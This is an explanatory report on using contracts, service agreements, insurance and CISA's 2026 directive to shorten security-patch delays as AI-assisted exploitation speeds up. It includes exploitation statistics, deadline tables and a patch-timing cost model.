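# Using contracts, service agreements and insurance to speed up security fixes as AI speeds up attacks

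## How fast attackers and defenders move, and who owes whom a fix

Some software mistakes let an outsider do things the owner never intended, such as reading files or running programs on someone else's server. These mistakes are called vulnerabilities, or flaws. Software makers fix them by issuing updates called patches, but a patch does nothing until somebody installs it, and organisations often take weeks or months to do so. Attackers take advantage of this delay. Governments have tried to shorten it by regulation. Private parties can also try to shorten it through their contracts for software and services and through cyber insurance. How much these agreements can achieve depends on how long the delay is, which party causes it, and what attackers can do in the meantime.

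CVE-2025-53770 is a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint Server, which companies run on their own machines to store and share documents. The identifier comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public register of disclosed flaws. In 2025, attackers had a working exploit, meaning code or a method that uses a flaw to attack a system, before Microsoft had a patch, which made the flaw a zero-day. At least two groups used it in that period, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, a news report on the casework of Google's incident-response firm. Microsoft shipped patches in late July. Three more groups then exploited the flaw on servers that still lacked the patch, and one criminal group used it to plant ransomware.

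The episode ended for a customer once it remediated the flaw, which means installing the patch or taking the server out of use. A customer that could not do either immediately could take the weaker step of mitigation, which means making the flaw harder to use without removing it, for instance by cutting the server off from the internet. Customers have two common guides to urgency. The CVSS score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 but does not reflect whether attackers are using it. The KEV (Known Exploited Vulnerabilities) catalog, kept by the US cyber agency CISA, lists flaws that attackers have used, including the SharePoint flaw.

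### Two clocks, several contracts

The repair of that flaw was delayed twice. The first delay lasted until Microsoft shipped a patch, and only Microsoft could shorten it. The second lasted until the patch was installed on each server, and Microsoft could do little about it because the customer's staff or a contractor ran the machine. These delays are the maker's clock and the user's clock. A clause that sets one deadline for "fixing vulnerabilities" without specifying which clock it covers can lead to a dispute when a fix is urgent, since a customer cannot install a patch until the maker ships it, and the maker usually cannot install it on a machine run by someone else.

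Different agreements bear on each clock. Terms vary a lot from one deal to the next, but the usual pattern looks like this:

| Agreement | Between | Clock it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Software licence and support contract | Maker and customer | Maker's clock: access to patches, sometimes a target time for producing them |
| Cloud service agreement | Provider and customer | Both, if the provider writes the software it runs; otherwise mainly the user's clock |
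| Managed service agreement | Outside IT contractor and customer | User's clock |
| Supply contract | Customer, as a supplier, and its own buyers | User's clock |
| Cyber insurance policy | Insurer and customer | User's clock, through price and conditions of cover |
| Reinsurance treaty | Insurer and reinsurer (the insurer's own insurer) | Neither directly |

Measurable promises about service usually appear in a service-level agreement (SLA), the part of a contract that sets performance targets, such as hours to fix a fault, and the remedy for missing them.

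An insurer owes its policyholder money after a loss but owes nobody a fix, so it can only make delay more expensive. The reinsurer, which insures the insurer, is most concerned about many policyholders suffering losses at once. Software users may have nobody who owes them a fix, because much software is open source, and volunteers publish it under free licences that typically disclaim any duty to repair it.

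A growing share of breaches involves these chains. Breaches that involved a third party, such as a supplier or a software vendor, rose by 60% in a year and reached 48% of all breaches, according to Verizon's annual *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which pools incident data from almost a hundred contributors.

### What a negative time to exploit means

Time to exploit is the interval between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first known use in an attack. The most widely quoted figures come from Mandiant, which averages the number of days from patch to first exploitation, counting exploitation before the patch as negative. The mean was 63 days in 2018 (2018–19 according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*) and 32 days in 2021–22. It fell to five days in 2023 and, as Help Net Security reported, to minus one in 2024. *M-Trends 2026*,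 Mandiant's annual account of its investigations, estimates minus seven for 2025 (Kutscher, 2026).

Installing patches quickly still helps when the mean time from patch to first attack is negative. In an invented example, attackers first exploit seven of ten flaws 25 days before the patch and the other three 35 days after it, so the mean is minus seven days. A customer who installs every patch within 30 days is ahead of the first attack on those three flaws, but no customer could have patched the other seven in time. A negative mean reflects patches that makers released after attacks had begun, which is a reason to have mitigations ready. Fast installation helps even with these zero-days, because the first attack hits only a few victims and, as in the SharePoint case, more attackers typically arrive once the patch is out.

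The mixture in the example is close to a real one. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a summary posted on Google's security forum, reports that Mandiant studied 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023 and found that 97 were zero-days. The other 41 were n-days, flaws whose first known exploitation came after the patch. The n-day figures are the useful ones for a contract that binds the user. Attackers exploited 12% of the n-days within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, an article on the same data. A customer who always patched within a week would therefore have patched about 70% of them before the first known attack. That share has probably shrunk since 2023.

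Mandiant estimates some of the dates in its series because victims often do not disclose when they were first attacked, or give only the month or quarter. CPO Magazine also suggested that better detection may explain part of the fall, because investigators now catch early attacks they would have missed before. The early years are the least reliable. *Zero Day Clock* (2026), a jericho.blog critique of a different tracker that also starts in 2018, pointed out that almost nobody was recording known exploitation then. The number of zero-days has not surged. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), at Google's threat intelligence group, counted 90 in 2025 against 100 in 2023, when the mean was still positive. The mean alone cannot show whether attackers are exploiting flaws in secret for longer before a patch or attacking sooner after one, because either would lower it.

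Other trackers give a milder picture. The security firm VulnCheck keeps its own record of exploited flaws, and its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the share attacked on or before the day of CVE publication fell from 28.93% in 2025 to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. But the median time from publication to known exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80. The 80 days can't be compared directly with minus seven days, because VulnCheck counts from publication instead of the patch, covers a different set of flaws, and reports a median. The choice of average alone can make a large difference. In Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, the median time to a flaw's inclusion in CISA's KEV catalog fell from 8.5 days to 5, while the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5.

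These figures cover only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found first evidence of exploitation for 495 CVEs in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs issued, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Anyone drafting a repair deadline has to account for the fact that nearly all flaws are harmless in practice, but attackers may already be exploiting the few that matter by the time a patch appears.

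Detecting intruders after they break in also does little to make up for a slow patch. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to another group, which steals data or deploys ransomware. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off was more than eight hours in 2022. Kutscher reported that it had fallen to 22 seconds by 2025.

### What AI has done to the cost of an exploit

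Little of the fall in time to exploit up to 2025 can be shown to result from AI. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributed most successful intrusions to ordinary human and systemic failures. But laboratory evidence already showed a steep drop in cost.

Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, built CVE-Genie, a system that tries to reproduce a flaw from its public CVE entry with no human help. It gathers the source code, the security advisory and the patch. Then it rebuilds the vulnerable version of the software in a test environment, writes an exploit, and writes a separate program that checks whether the exploit works. At most stages, one AI agent does the job and a second criticises the result. Without this structure, a single agent with the same tools reproduced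 none of 15 flaws that the full system handled reliably.

CVE-Genie reproduced 428 (51%) of 841 flaws published between June 2024 and May 2025, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. If that average includes the failed attempts, each success cost about $5.44. Of the 428 flaws, 231 had no public demonstration exploit to copy. The CVE-Genie paper cites an earlier project in which people spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws by hand, or close to ten hours each.

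In one of the paper's smaller experiments, the researchers withheld the patch, and the agents' success on the 15 reliable cases dropped to ten because they no longer knew where in the code to look. With only the short public description, they still managed nine. A patch therefore also shows attackers where the flaw is, and cheap AI labour helps them read it faster. Every customer who has not installed the patch is exposed.

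These results carry over only partly to real attacks. Every flaw in the set had public source code. CVE-Genie succeeded on 45% of flaws in web applications and 73% in software libraries but only 18% in desktop programs, and it could not operate a graphical interface. It worked against software it had installed itself, with no defences or monitoring. It also started from flaws that had already been reported, so it did not discover any new ones. But the models dated from early 2025, and the researchers capped each attempt at $5 and 45 minutes. Of the 198 attempts that failed because they ran out of time or money, about 80% exceeded the cost limit. With current models and a larger budget, the success rate for software of this kind is more likely to be above 51% than below it.

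Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had chained several minor bugs into one working exploit, according to *Half Of Security Leaders Knowingly Leave Critical Flaws Open* (Hinton, 2026), an article for an insurance trade site. If that becomes routine, low severity scores will be less reassuring, because each score rates a bug on its own. Google has also reported the first attacker it has caught with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that.

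The strongest evidence against alarm is VulnCheck's report that, of 1,061 CVEs people had found with AI tools, only 14 had shown evidence of real-world exploitation. A VulnCheck researcher quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* concluded that frontier models so far look more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. That seems right for flaws that AI finds, but the count leaves out the case CVE-Genie simulated, in which a human finds the flaw, the maker patches it, and AI then writes the exploit.

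Attackers also do not use every exploit that exists. Among 2023 flaws with at least one public exploit or demonstration, 72% had no known use by attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Difficulty and the value of the target seemed to predict attacks better. Since attackers left many free exploits unused, making exploits easier to get helps them only where getting one was the obstacle. *After Mythos*, which Hoffman and Uddagiri wrote for Bitsight and Moody's, companies that sell risk data to insurers, treats it as an open question whether AI raises the rate at which known flaws turn into reliable exploits. It also warns against equating faster attacks with larger losses, because a disaster for an insurer requires many policyholders to depend heavily on the same broken component.

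### How long repairs take

Defenders got slower in 2025. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV-listed flaws that year, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to full resolution rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop reported that the figures cover more than 13,000 organisations. Verizon's data stops in November 2025, before the 2026 AI models arrived. CISA has set federal agencies a three-day deadline for fixing some flaws.

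Qualys, a security firm that supplies data to Verizon, attributes the decline to volume. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), written for Qualys, reports that 35% of KEV-linked instances (individual copies of a flaw on individual machines) were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier. The median time from detection to closure held steady at nine days, and organisations closed more instances than ever, but the number of instances had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Verizon also found that the median organisation faced 50% more KEV flaws than the year before.

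The nine-day and 43-day figures can both be true, because nine days is the typical time to close one instance of a flaw and 43 days is the typical time to fix every instance. Half the machines may be patched within two weeks while a forgotten server stays vulnerable for months, and an attacker needs only that server. A supplier who promises a "median patch time" can keep the promise and still leave the server exposed, so the choice of measure in a contract can have real financial consequences. Abbasi argued that automated repair will close the gap and that more spending on manual work will not. Qualys sells tools for automated repair, so the claim about automation deserves more suspicion than the claim about manual work.

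Companies fix vulnerabilities outside the KEV list even more slowly. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life*, which covers open findings in general, reports that most enterprises need roughly five months to halve their open exposure. It lists enforceable SLAs among the factors that affect this pace.

Some of the delay is deliberate. In September 2026 Wakefield Research surveyed 1,300 security leaders in nine markets, and 54% said their organisation knowingly leaves high- or critical-severity flaws unpatched at least sometimes. Chainguard, which sells hardened open-source components, paid for the survey, and as Hinton noted, its conclusion that companies should stop shipping flaws in the first place is also its sales pitch. The wording is also loose, since "at least sometimes" covers both a firm that left one isolated test server unpatched and a firm that ignores patches for a year. Still,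 respondents had little reason to exaggerate their own neglect, and the survey asked whether they left flaws unpatched by choice, which scan data cannot show.

Of the same respondents, 19% said they could patch a new zero-day within a day, and another 51% said within one to three days. Verizon's median time to finish patching was 43 days, so those answers look like best-case estimates for an emergency. A buyer who relies on a supplier's questionnaire gets the same kind of answer.

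### Why organisations wait

In the survey, 66% of companies with at least $1 billion in revenue admitted to leaving serious flaws open, against 27% of those under $250 million. Smaller companies were more likely to cite limited capacity, with 59% reporting trouble testing a patch before deployment, against 45% of the largest. Testing takes time because a patch can break programs that depend on the software it changes. Large companies talked more about trade-offs. Among them, 46% said revenue-generating work takes priority over patching, against 26% of smaller firms, and 48% called patching too disruptive to operations. Installing a patch often requires a restart, and restarting a payment system or a production line costs money that day, even though the attack the patch would prevent may never happen.

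Lack of money for tools seems to be a smaller part of the problem. Of all respondents, 70% said budget for defence against AI-driven threats was easy to secure, and 39% had bought tools they had not yet rolled out.

Some old equipment runs software that its maker no longer patches, so the only way to fix a flaw is to buy a replacement. A 14-day patching deadline can't solve this, but a contract can require the owner to retire the machine or isolate it from the network.

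A firm bears the whole cost of restarting its systems to install a patch, but if it waits and is breached, part of the loss falls on others, such as the customers whose data leaks. A large company with a formal risk programme may deliberately leave a flaw open. Doing so tends to create a written record of the flaws it chose not to fix, which insurers, regulators and opposing lawyers may later want to read.

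## Choosing which flaws get a deadline and how short to make it

Attackers use only a small share of flaws, and repair teams already fall behind on those. A single deadline for every flaw will be either too long for the dangerous ones or impossible to meet for the rest. Whoever sets a deadline therefore needs a trigger, meaning a rule that picks out the urgent flaws, and also has to choose the number of days, the event that starts the count, and whether a mitigation is enough to meet the deadline. CISA made all of these choices for US federal agencies in June 2026, and private drafters are likely to copy many of them.

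### Three possible triggers

The traditional trigger for a deadline is a severity score. A typical policy gives staff 14 days to fix anything that CVSS rates critical, and some insurers use the same score to exclude losses. The score is public and free, so the parties seldom have to argue about whether a flaw qualifies. But far too many flaws qualify. In July 2025 the cyber insurer Coalition counted 61,764 flaws with a score of 8.0 or higher, and attackers were known to have exploited 732 of them, or 1.2%.

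A severity trigger also misses some flaws that attackers are using. In June 2026 CISA added a flaw in Cisco's Catalyst SD-WAN Manager, which controls the links between a company's sites, to the KEV catalog. Its CVSS score was 6.5, according to *CISA's BOD 26-04 rewrites the KEV patch clock* (ENKVA, 2026), a newsletter issue for outside IT contractors. A clause that set deadlines only for scores of 8.0 or higher would not have covered it.

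Known exploitation is a much narrower trigger, and the KEV catalog makes it easy to write into an agreement because each entry has a date that anyone can look up. But CISA lists a flaw only after someone has been attacked and evidence has reached the agency. ENKVA reports that attackers were exploiting a flaw in a LiteSpeed plugin for web-hosting servers in May 2026, but CISA did not list it until 15 June. Garrity wrote in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that evidence of exploitation often appears days, months or even years before a KEV listing. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells a rival catalog, but the LiteSpeed dates support the claim about shorter delays.

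The third option is a decision table, which sets the deadline by combining several facts about the flaw and the machine. It can give a short deadline to a flaw nobody is known to have exploited yet, if an attacker could easily use it against thousands of machines. It can also allow more time for an exploited flaw on a machine that outsiders cannot reach. But it needs more inputs, some of which the parties may not know or may disagree about.

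### CISA's directive

CISA chose a decision table for its Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026. The directive is compulsory for federal civilian agencies, but it does not cover national security systems and binds contractors only where their contracts require it. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) cites, as one reason for the change, the risk that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch and an attack. The directive replaces BOD 19-02, a 2019 directive that gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems, and BOD 22-01, a 2021 directive that created the KEV catalog and generally gave them about two weeks to fix each entry.

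The new deadline depends on four yes-or-no questions. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from a vulnerability research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines them:

- **KEV status:** Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- **Exposure:** Can strangers reach the machine over a public network such as the internet?
- **Automation:** Can an attacker reliably automate the attack from finding targets through to exploiting them?
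- **Impact:** Does the exploit give total control of the software, or disclose everything on the system? Anything less counts as partial.

CISA publishes whether a flaw is in its KEV catalog, whether attackers can automate its exploitation, and what its impact is. Each agency has to work out for itself which of its machines are exposed. According to Automox, which sells patching software, a machine whose exposure is unknown counts as exposed.

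The 16 combinations in the directive's table of deadlines, as CERT/CC transcribes it, fit in a grid:

| | In KEV, exposed | In KEV, not exposed | Not in KEV, exposed | Not in KEV, not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Automatable, total control** | 3 days + forensic check | 3 days + forensic check | 3 days | 60 days |
| **Automatable, partial control** | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| **Not automatable, total control** | 3 days + forensic check | 14 days | 14 days | Next upgrade |
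| **Not automatable, partial control** | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days | Next upgrade |

A KEV-listed flaw never gets a deadline longer than 14 days. A flaw that is not in the catalog can still get a three-day deadline if the machine is exposed and an attacker can automate an exploit that gives total control, so at least the worst flaws can get a short deadline before they are listed.

Below the top tier, the deadlines in this table depend on which of the four criteria a flaw meets, not only on how many. A flaw whose only "yes" is its KEV listing gets 14 days, while one whose only "yes" is total control can wait for the next upgrade. Summaries of the table differ, and some have errors that would matter in a contract. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* explained the deadlines by the number of criteria met, which works only for the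 top tier. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official quoted in AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*, said that flaws meeting three or more criteria need a patch within three days, which matches the table.

Automox rightly warned against counting, but it wrongly said that a KEV-listed, automatable flaw that gives total control moves to a slower tier if the machine is not exposed. The table still gives that flaw three days and a forensic check. ENKVA's advice that everything internal-only drops a tier is wrong for the same flaw. A drafter should copy the table itself, not a summary of it.

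In the forensic check, staff look for signs that an attacker broke in before the patch was installed. The check applies to KEV-listed flaws that give an attacker total control, if the machine is exposed or the attack can be automated. CISA's guidance gives an hourly timetable, summarised by Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington. Within two hours of the KEV listing, the agency should decide whether the check applies. During the first day, staff copy the machine's memory before installing the patch, because switching the machine off would erase that evidence. They analyse the evidence on the second day and report on the third. CISA therefore expects agencies to patch these flaws within about 24 hours and spend most of the three days investigating.

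The slowest tier, "next upgrade", lets a flaw wait until the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which may be months away. CyberScoop reported that CISA tested the tiers on one large agency's flaws and found that 1% fell into the three-day tier and 60% could wait for an upgrade. AFCEA reported the same figures as though they covered all agencies. Even 1% can be a lot of work. A hypothetical agency with a million open findings would have 10,000 to fix in three days.

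The directive required agencies to start revising their policies at once, update their procedures within 60 days and start meeting its deadlines within 180 days, by 7 December 2026. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its own matching rules (FedRAMP, 2026). CISA was already using short deadlines before December. runZero, a security firm, counted 31 KEV entries with three-day deadlines when it wrote about the directive. In late October, CISA gave agencies until that Thursday to deal with exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

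It is uncertain whether agencies can keep up. Butera said CISA discussed the timing with several of them and chose three days over 24 hours because it believed they could meet the longer deadline. Tod Beardsley, a former head of CISA's KEV section who now works for runZero, wrote on LinkedIn that three-day deadlines would probably be frequent and that he doubted more than a hundred agencies could keep to them today. In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warned that people might mistake them for a schedule that every organisation should follow.

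Missing data is a more basic problem. Garrity found that CISA had published the automation and impact answers for only 45.8% of CVEs, so agencies would have to assess the rest by hand. VulnCheck has a commercial interest here because it sells those answers, but the gap is easy to check. Carpenter (2026), in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*, added that few commercial scanning tools could handle this kind of table when the directive came out. NIST, the US standards agency, had promised to add the missing fields to its public vulnerability database from 17 June. A private contract that uses the table should therefore specify what happens when an answer is missing. Treating a missing answer as "yes" protects the buyer but creates many needless emergencies.

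### Shorter deadlines, softer duties

India's computer emergency agency set much shorter times two weeks before CISA did. CERT-In (2026) published a blueprint for defending against AI-assisted attacks on 25 May, with a table of what it calls indicative timelines:

| Flaw | Expected response |
|---|---|
| Known exploited, on internet-facing and most valuable systems | Contain at once; patch, mitigate or remove exposure within 12 hours "where feasible" |
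| Critical, reachable from outside | Patch, mitigate or remove exposure within 1 day |
| Known exploited, on internal systems | Patch or mitigate within 1 day, unless documented compensating controls are in place |
| Critical, on high-value internal systems | Patch or mitigate within 3 days |
| High severity | Patch or mitigate within 5 days, according to risk |

The Hacker News (2026) reported this as a requirement to patch within 12 hours, but it is less strict than that. An organisation can meet the 12-hour deadline by taking a server off the internet, and the phrase "where feasible" allows an exception for one that cannot do so. CISA gives more time but accepts fewer alternatives to patching.

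The Indian table also relies on severity for three of its five lines. Coalition's count suggests that the last line, if it required a five-day response for every high-severity flaw, would cover tens of thousands of flaws that attackers have never been known to exploit. The words "according to risk" will have to narrow that requirement considerably. A buyer who copied the table into a contract without them would get either a supplier in permanent breach or a clause that neither side enforces.

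### What the 2021 deadlines achieved

Federal agencies had to meet KEV deadlines under BOD 22-01 for more than four years. They had to report their progress, but CISA did not penalise those that ran late, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

A 2024 Bitsight study, based on the company's scans of organisations worldwide, found that the median KEV-listed flaw took about six months to fix, compared with about 20 months for the median unlisted flaw. It also found that federal agencies met CISA's deadlines more often than other organisations did. The gap in fix times is weak evidence that the deadlines sped up fixes, because listed flaws are also the ones that make the news. The comparison between agencies and other organisations is better evidence, since both saw the same list but only the agencies had to act on it. It still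 can't separate the effect of that duty from the effect of other help agencies get from CISA, such as regular network scans.

Firms outside government were free to ignore the deadlines, but Automox says that auditors and insurers began citing the KEV catalog in their questionnaires within a couple of years. Even so, in Verizon's data, organisations fully fixed a smaller share of KEV flaws in 2025 than the year before. The catalog probably changed the order in which organisations fixed things much more than it changed their speed. A deadline with no consequence attached seems to add some urgency, but far less than a two-week limit calls for.

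### When the count starts and what stops it

A three-day deadline can end on different dates, depending on the event that starts it. Oracle released an emergency patch for a flaw in PeopleSoft, its personnel and finance software, on Wednesday 10 June 2026, after attackers had begun using the flaw. CISA listed the flaw on Friday 12 June, with a due date of Monday 15 June. If the three days had started when the patch was released, they would have ended on Saturday 13 June. If they had started when a customer found the flaw in its own systems, a customer that scanned monthly might have had until July.

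Each starting point has a drawback:

- **Public disclosure** gives everyone the same date, but the maker may not have a patch yet, so the user can be late before a repair exists.
- **Release of the patch** is fairest to the user. It imposes no duty during a zero-day, when the danger may be greatest.
- **KEV listing** confines the duty to flaws that matter and gives a date that is hard to dispute. It comes late, as the LiteSpeed case showed, and most flaws are never listed.
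- **Notice or discovery** protects a party that did not know. It also rewards a party for not looking.

The maker's deadline most naturally runs from notice, because the maker can start work on a patch as soon as somebody reports the flaw. The other possible starting points mostly concern the user.

CISA counts the deadline in calendar days, starting when it adds the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list or when the agency finds the flaw on a machine, whichever comes first. The time to fix a KEV flaw therefore runs out even if the agency doesn't scan for it. For unlisted flaws, an agency can still delay the deadline by not scanning, which may be why CISA (2026) also tells agencies to keep allowing CISA's scans and to confirm their internet addresses every quarter.

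Under the rule, deadlines change as the facts change, so a flaw on an internal machine can have a 60-day deadline when staff find it and a three-day deadline once CISA lists it. If the three days still count from the day staff found the flaw, the agency could already be weeks late when CISA lists it. A private contract should close this gap by restarting the count whenever a flaw moves to a shorter deadline.

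CISA treats the patch as the normal repair and tells agencies to contact it when installing one would be severely difficult. Taking a machine off the internet does not count as a repair, but it can extend the deadline. For an unlisted flaw that is automatable and gives total control, the deadline goes from three days to 60. For a listed flaw that gives total control but is not automatable, it goes from three days to 14. Disconnection doesn't change the deadline for a listed flaw that is automatable and gives total control, presumably because an intruder already inside the network can still exploit the flaw.

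Wiley Rein pointed out that the directive does not cover flaws that have no patch. India's blueprint does, and its options include isolating the machine, restricting access or switching off the vulnerable feature until a patch arrives. A sensible clause can combine the two approaches by requiring a mitigation within hours of notice and a patch within days of its release. The mitigation should have an expiry date. Without one, an emergency firewall rule can satisfy the contract for years while the flaw stays unpatched, and someone who no longer remembers the rule's purpose may then remove it.

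### How long is it worth waiting?

A short deadline increases the risk of installing a faulty patch, because patches sometimes break things. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) weighed that risk against the risk that an administrator who waits too long may be attacked. *When should one apply security patches?*, an article on the Linux news site LWN, described their method as finding the point where two cost curves cross. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams later built a richer model of the same trade-off, in which each new patch is a shock to both the secrecy of a firm's data and the availability of its systems.

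A simplified version of the idea shows how sensitive the answer is to the speed of attackers. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a firm waits d days after a patch comes out before installing it. Its expected cost is

Cost(d) = B(1 − e^(−λd)) + O·q·e^(−μd)

The first part is the risk of waiting, where B is the loss from a breach ($2 million here) and λ is the chance per day that an attacker gets in through this flaw. The expression in brackets is the chance that an attacker has got in by day d. The second part is the risk of a bad patch, where O is the loss from an outage ($400,000 here) and q is the chance that the patch is faulty when it comes out (5% here). The chance of installing a faulty patch shrinks as other people find the fault and the maker replaces the patch. With μ at 0.2, that chance halves about every three and a half days.

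Waiting one more day adds roughly Bλ to the expected breach loss and saves roughly O·q·μ·e^(−μd) in expected outage loss. The best wait is the point at which the two balance:

d* = ln(O·q·μ / Bλ) / (μ − λ)

At the start, each day of waiting saves about $4,000 in expected outage loss. If λ is 0.0005, or about a 1.5% chance of a breach over a month, a day of waiting adds $1,000 in expected breach loss, and the best wait is about 7 days. If attackers become three times faster and λ rises to 0.0015, a day of waiting adds $3,000 and the best wait drops to about 1.5 days. Once λ reaches 0.002, the added breach loss cancels the saving from the start, and the firm should install the patch immediately.

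| Days waited | Expected cost, λ = 0.0005 | Expected cost, λ = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 1.5 | $16,300 | $19,300 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $20,000 |
| 7 | $11,900 | $25,800 |
| 14 | $15,200 | $42,800 |
| 30 | $29,800 | $88,100 |

At the higher attack rate, the cost hardly changes over the first three days of waiting and then climbs quickly. Three days is therefore a reasonable limit for an urgent flaw, though not the exact optimum, and waiting 14 days costs more than twice as much. At the lower rate, waiting a week costs less than waiting either three or 14 days.

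The formula can also show how much longer a firm waits when part of the loss falls on others. If others bear half of the $2 million loss, a firm that counts only its own half would wait about 5 days instead of 1.5 at the higher attack rate, and about 10 days instead of 7 at the lower rate. A contractual deadline, or a clause that makes the firm pay for its customers' losses, is meant to close that gap.

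The model treats the daily risk of attack as constant, whereas Mandiant's 2023 data showed attackers concentrating on the first days after a patch. It leaves out the labour of installing many patches at once, the constraint that most repair teams complain about. It also assumes that somebody else installs the patch first and finds any faults in it. If every customer waited a week, the faults would be found a week later and the wait would achieve nothing.

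### Bad patches and faster ones

The best wait before patching depends as much on how often patches are faulty as on how fast attackers are, and the evidence on faulty patches is old. Shostack, one of Beattie's co-authors, wrote on a security mailing list that about one patch in six in their study was eventually replaced, mostly within about 30 days. Some of the replaced patches may not have broken anything important, so the 5% fault rate in the example is not obviously too low. If the rate were 10%, the best wait at the lower attack rate would rise from 7 days to about 10.

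Faulty updates still cause large failures. In November 2026 a defective fix caused an outage of Microsoft's mail service, and in 2024 an update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows machines around the world. System owners who refuse to patch on the first day have such cases in mind, and a clause that penalises every hour of delay without allowing time for tests will make these accidents more likely.

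Testing on a small group of machines first is better than waiting for others to find the fault. In the model, this raises μ. If a pilot group and good monitoring revealed faults five times faster, the best wait at the lower attack rate would drop from 7 days to 3, and the expected cost would drop from about $11,900 to $4,000. At the higher rate, the best wait would stay just under two days, but the cost would fall by more than half. A contract can require a pilot installation within a day and the full rollout by day three.

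Automation makes the rollout easier on most machines. Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026) argues that most high-risk findings are on less important devices, such as staff computers, and firms should let software patch these automatically while people handle the difficult 10%. Qualys sells that software, but the model supports the argument. If an outage costs $40,000 instead of $400,000 and the breach loss stays the same, the firm should install the patch immediately at either attack rate. The breach loss often stays the same because an intruder can use an ordinary laptop to reach the rest of the network.

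AI may also help makers release fixes sooner by writing the patches. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. It reported in August 2025 that the finalists had found 54 of the flaws its organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. Planted flaws in a contest are easier to score than real ones in a product with thousands of customers, but models have improved a great deal since then. It is still unclear whether AI-written patches are good enough to justify shorter deadlines. A patch can remove a flaw, pass the maker's tests and still break a customer's payroll system, and the share of bad patches could rise if makers release many more of them with less human review. Buyers who want shorter deadlines because a maker uses AI to write patches should ask how often it has had to withdraw or replace those patches.

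Some delay comes from approval procedures rather than tools. Carpenter expects the three-day deadline to be hardest for large organisations with a change advisory board, a committee that approves changes to important systems. A board that meets on Thursdays cannot approve a patch in time for a flaw that CISA lists on Friday and wants fixed by Monday. An organisation that accepts a three-day deadline has to approve emergency patches as a category in advance and name someone who can halt one that goes wrong.

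## Turning a public deadline into a contract term

Federal agencies often have to patch machines they don't run. A contractor may host the machine, or the agency may rent the software from a cloud provider, and CISA's directive binds these companies only through a contract. Agencies must therefore review their contracts and work out what to change, as lawyers at Covington explain on their blog Inside Government Contracts.

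The directive covers any system that handles agency information on the agency's behalf, whoever runs it. Dawson's post for the Linux vendor CIQ, *BOD 26-04 and federal contractors*, advises contractors to map which of their systems are covered before an agency asks. A server that a contractor runs to process an agency's benefits claims would be covered, but the contractor's own payroll system normally would not. A company that only sells the agency a software licence is also not covered, because the agency runs the copy. The directive can therefore lead to contracts that give software users less time to install a fix, but it does not affect how long the software's maker takes to release one.

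### Changing a contract that already exists

Only a contracting officer can change a federal contract, so the agency's security staff have to persuade one that the current terms allow too much time for fixes. The officer then negotiates with the supplier. Under the Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 43 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2025), a version of the federal rules on contract changes, the parties should agree on the price of a change before it takes effect if they can do so without harming the government's interests. If the change could raise costs significantly and there is too little time to agree on a price, they should at least agree on a ceiling, unless that is impractical. An agency that asks for three-day patching partway through a contract should expect to pay for weekend staff.

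The supplier can also refuse, because the standard federal clause for commercial products and services, which include most software, allows changes only by written agreement of both parties. If the supplier will not sign, the agency can wait for the contract to expire, or end it early and find a replacement. New contracts are easier, because bidders can include the cost of the deadline in their offers. In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, lawyers at Wiley Rein expected contracting officers to put the new requirements into statements of work as well as future contracts.

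The government has moved faster on subjects other than patching. After Executive Order 14398, agencies had to add a new clause to existing contracts by 24 July 2026 and consider ending the contract of any supplier that refused it. Prime contractors had to impose the clause on subcontractors at every tier, according to the National Law Review (2026). By contrast, CISA left each agency to decide which contract modifications it needed.

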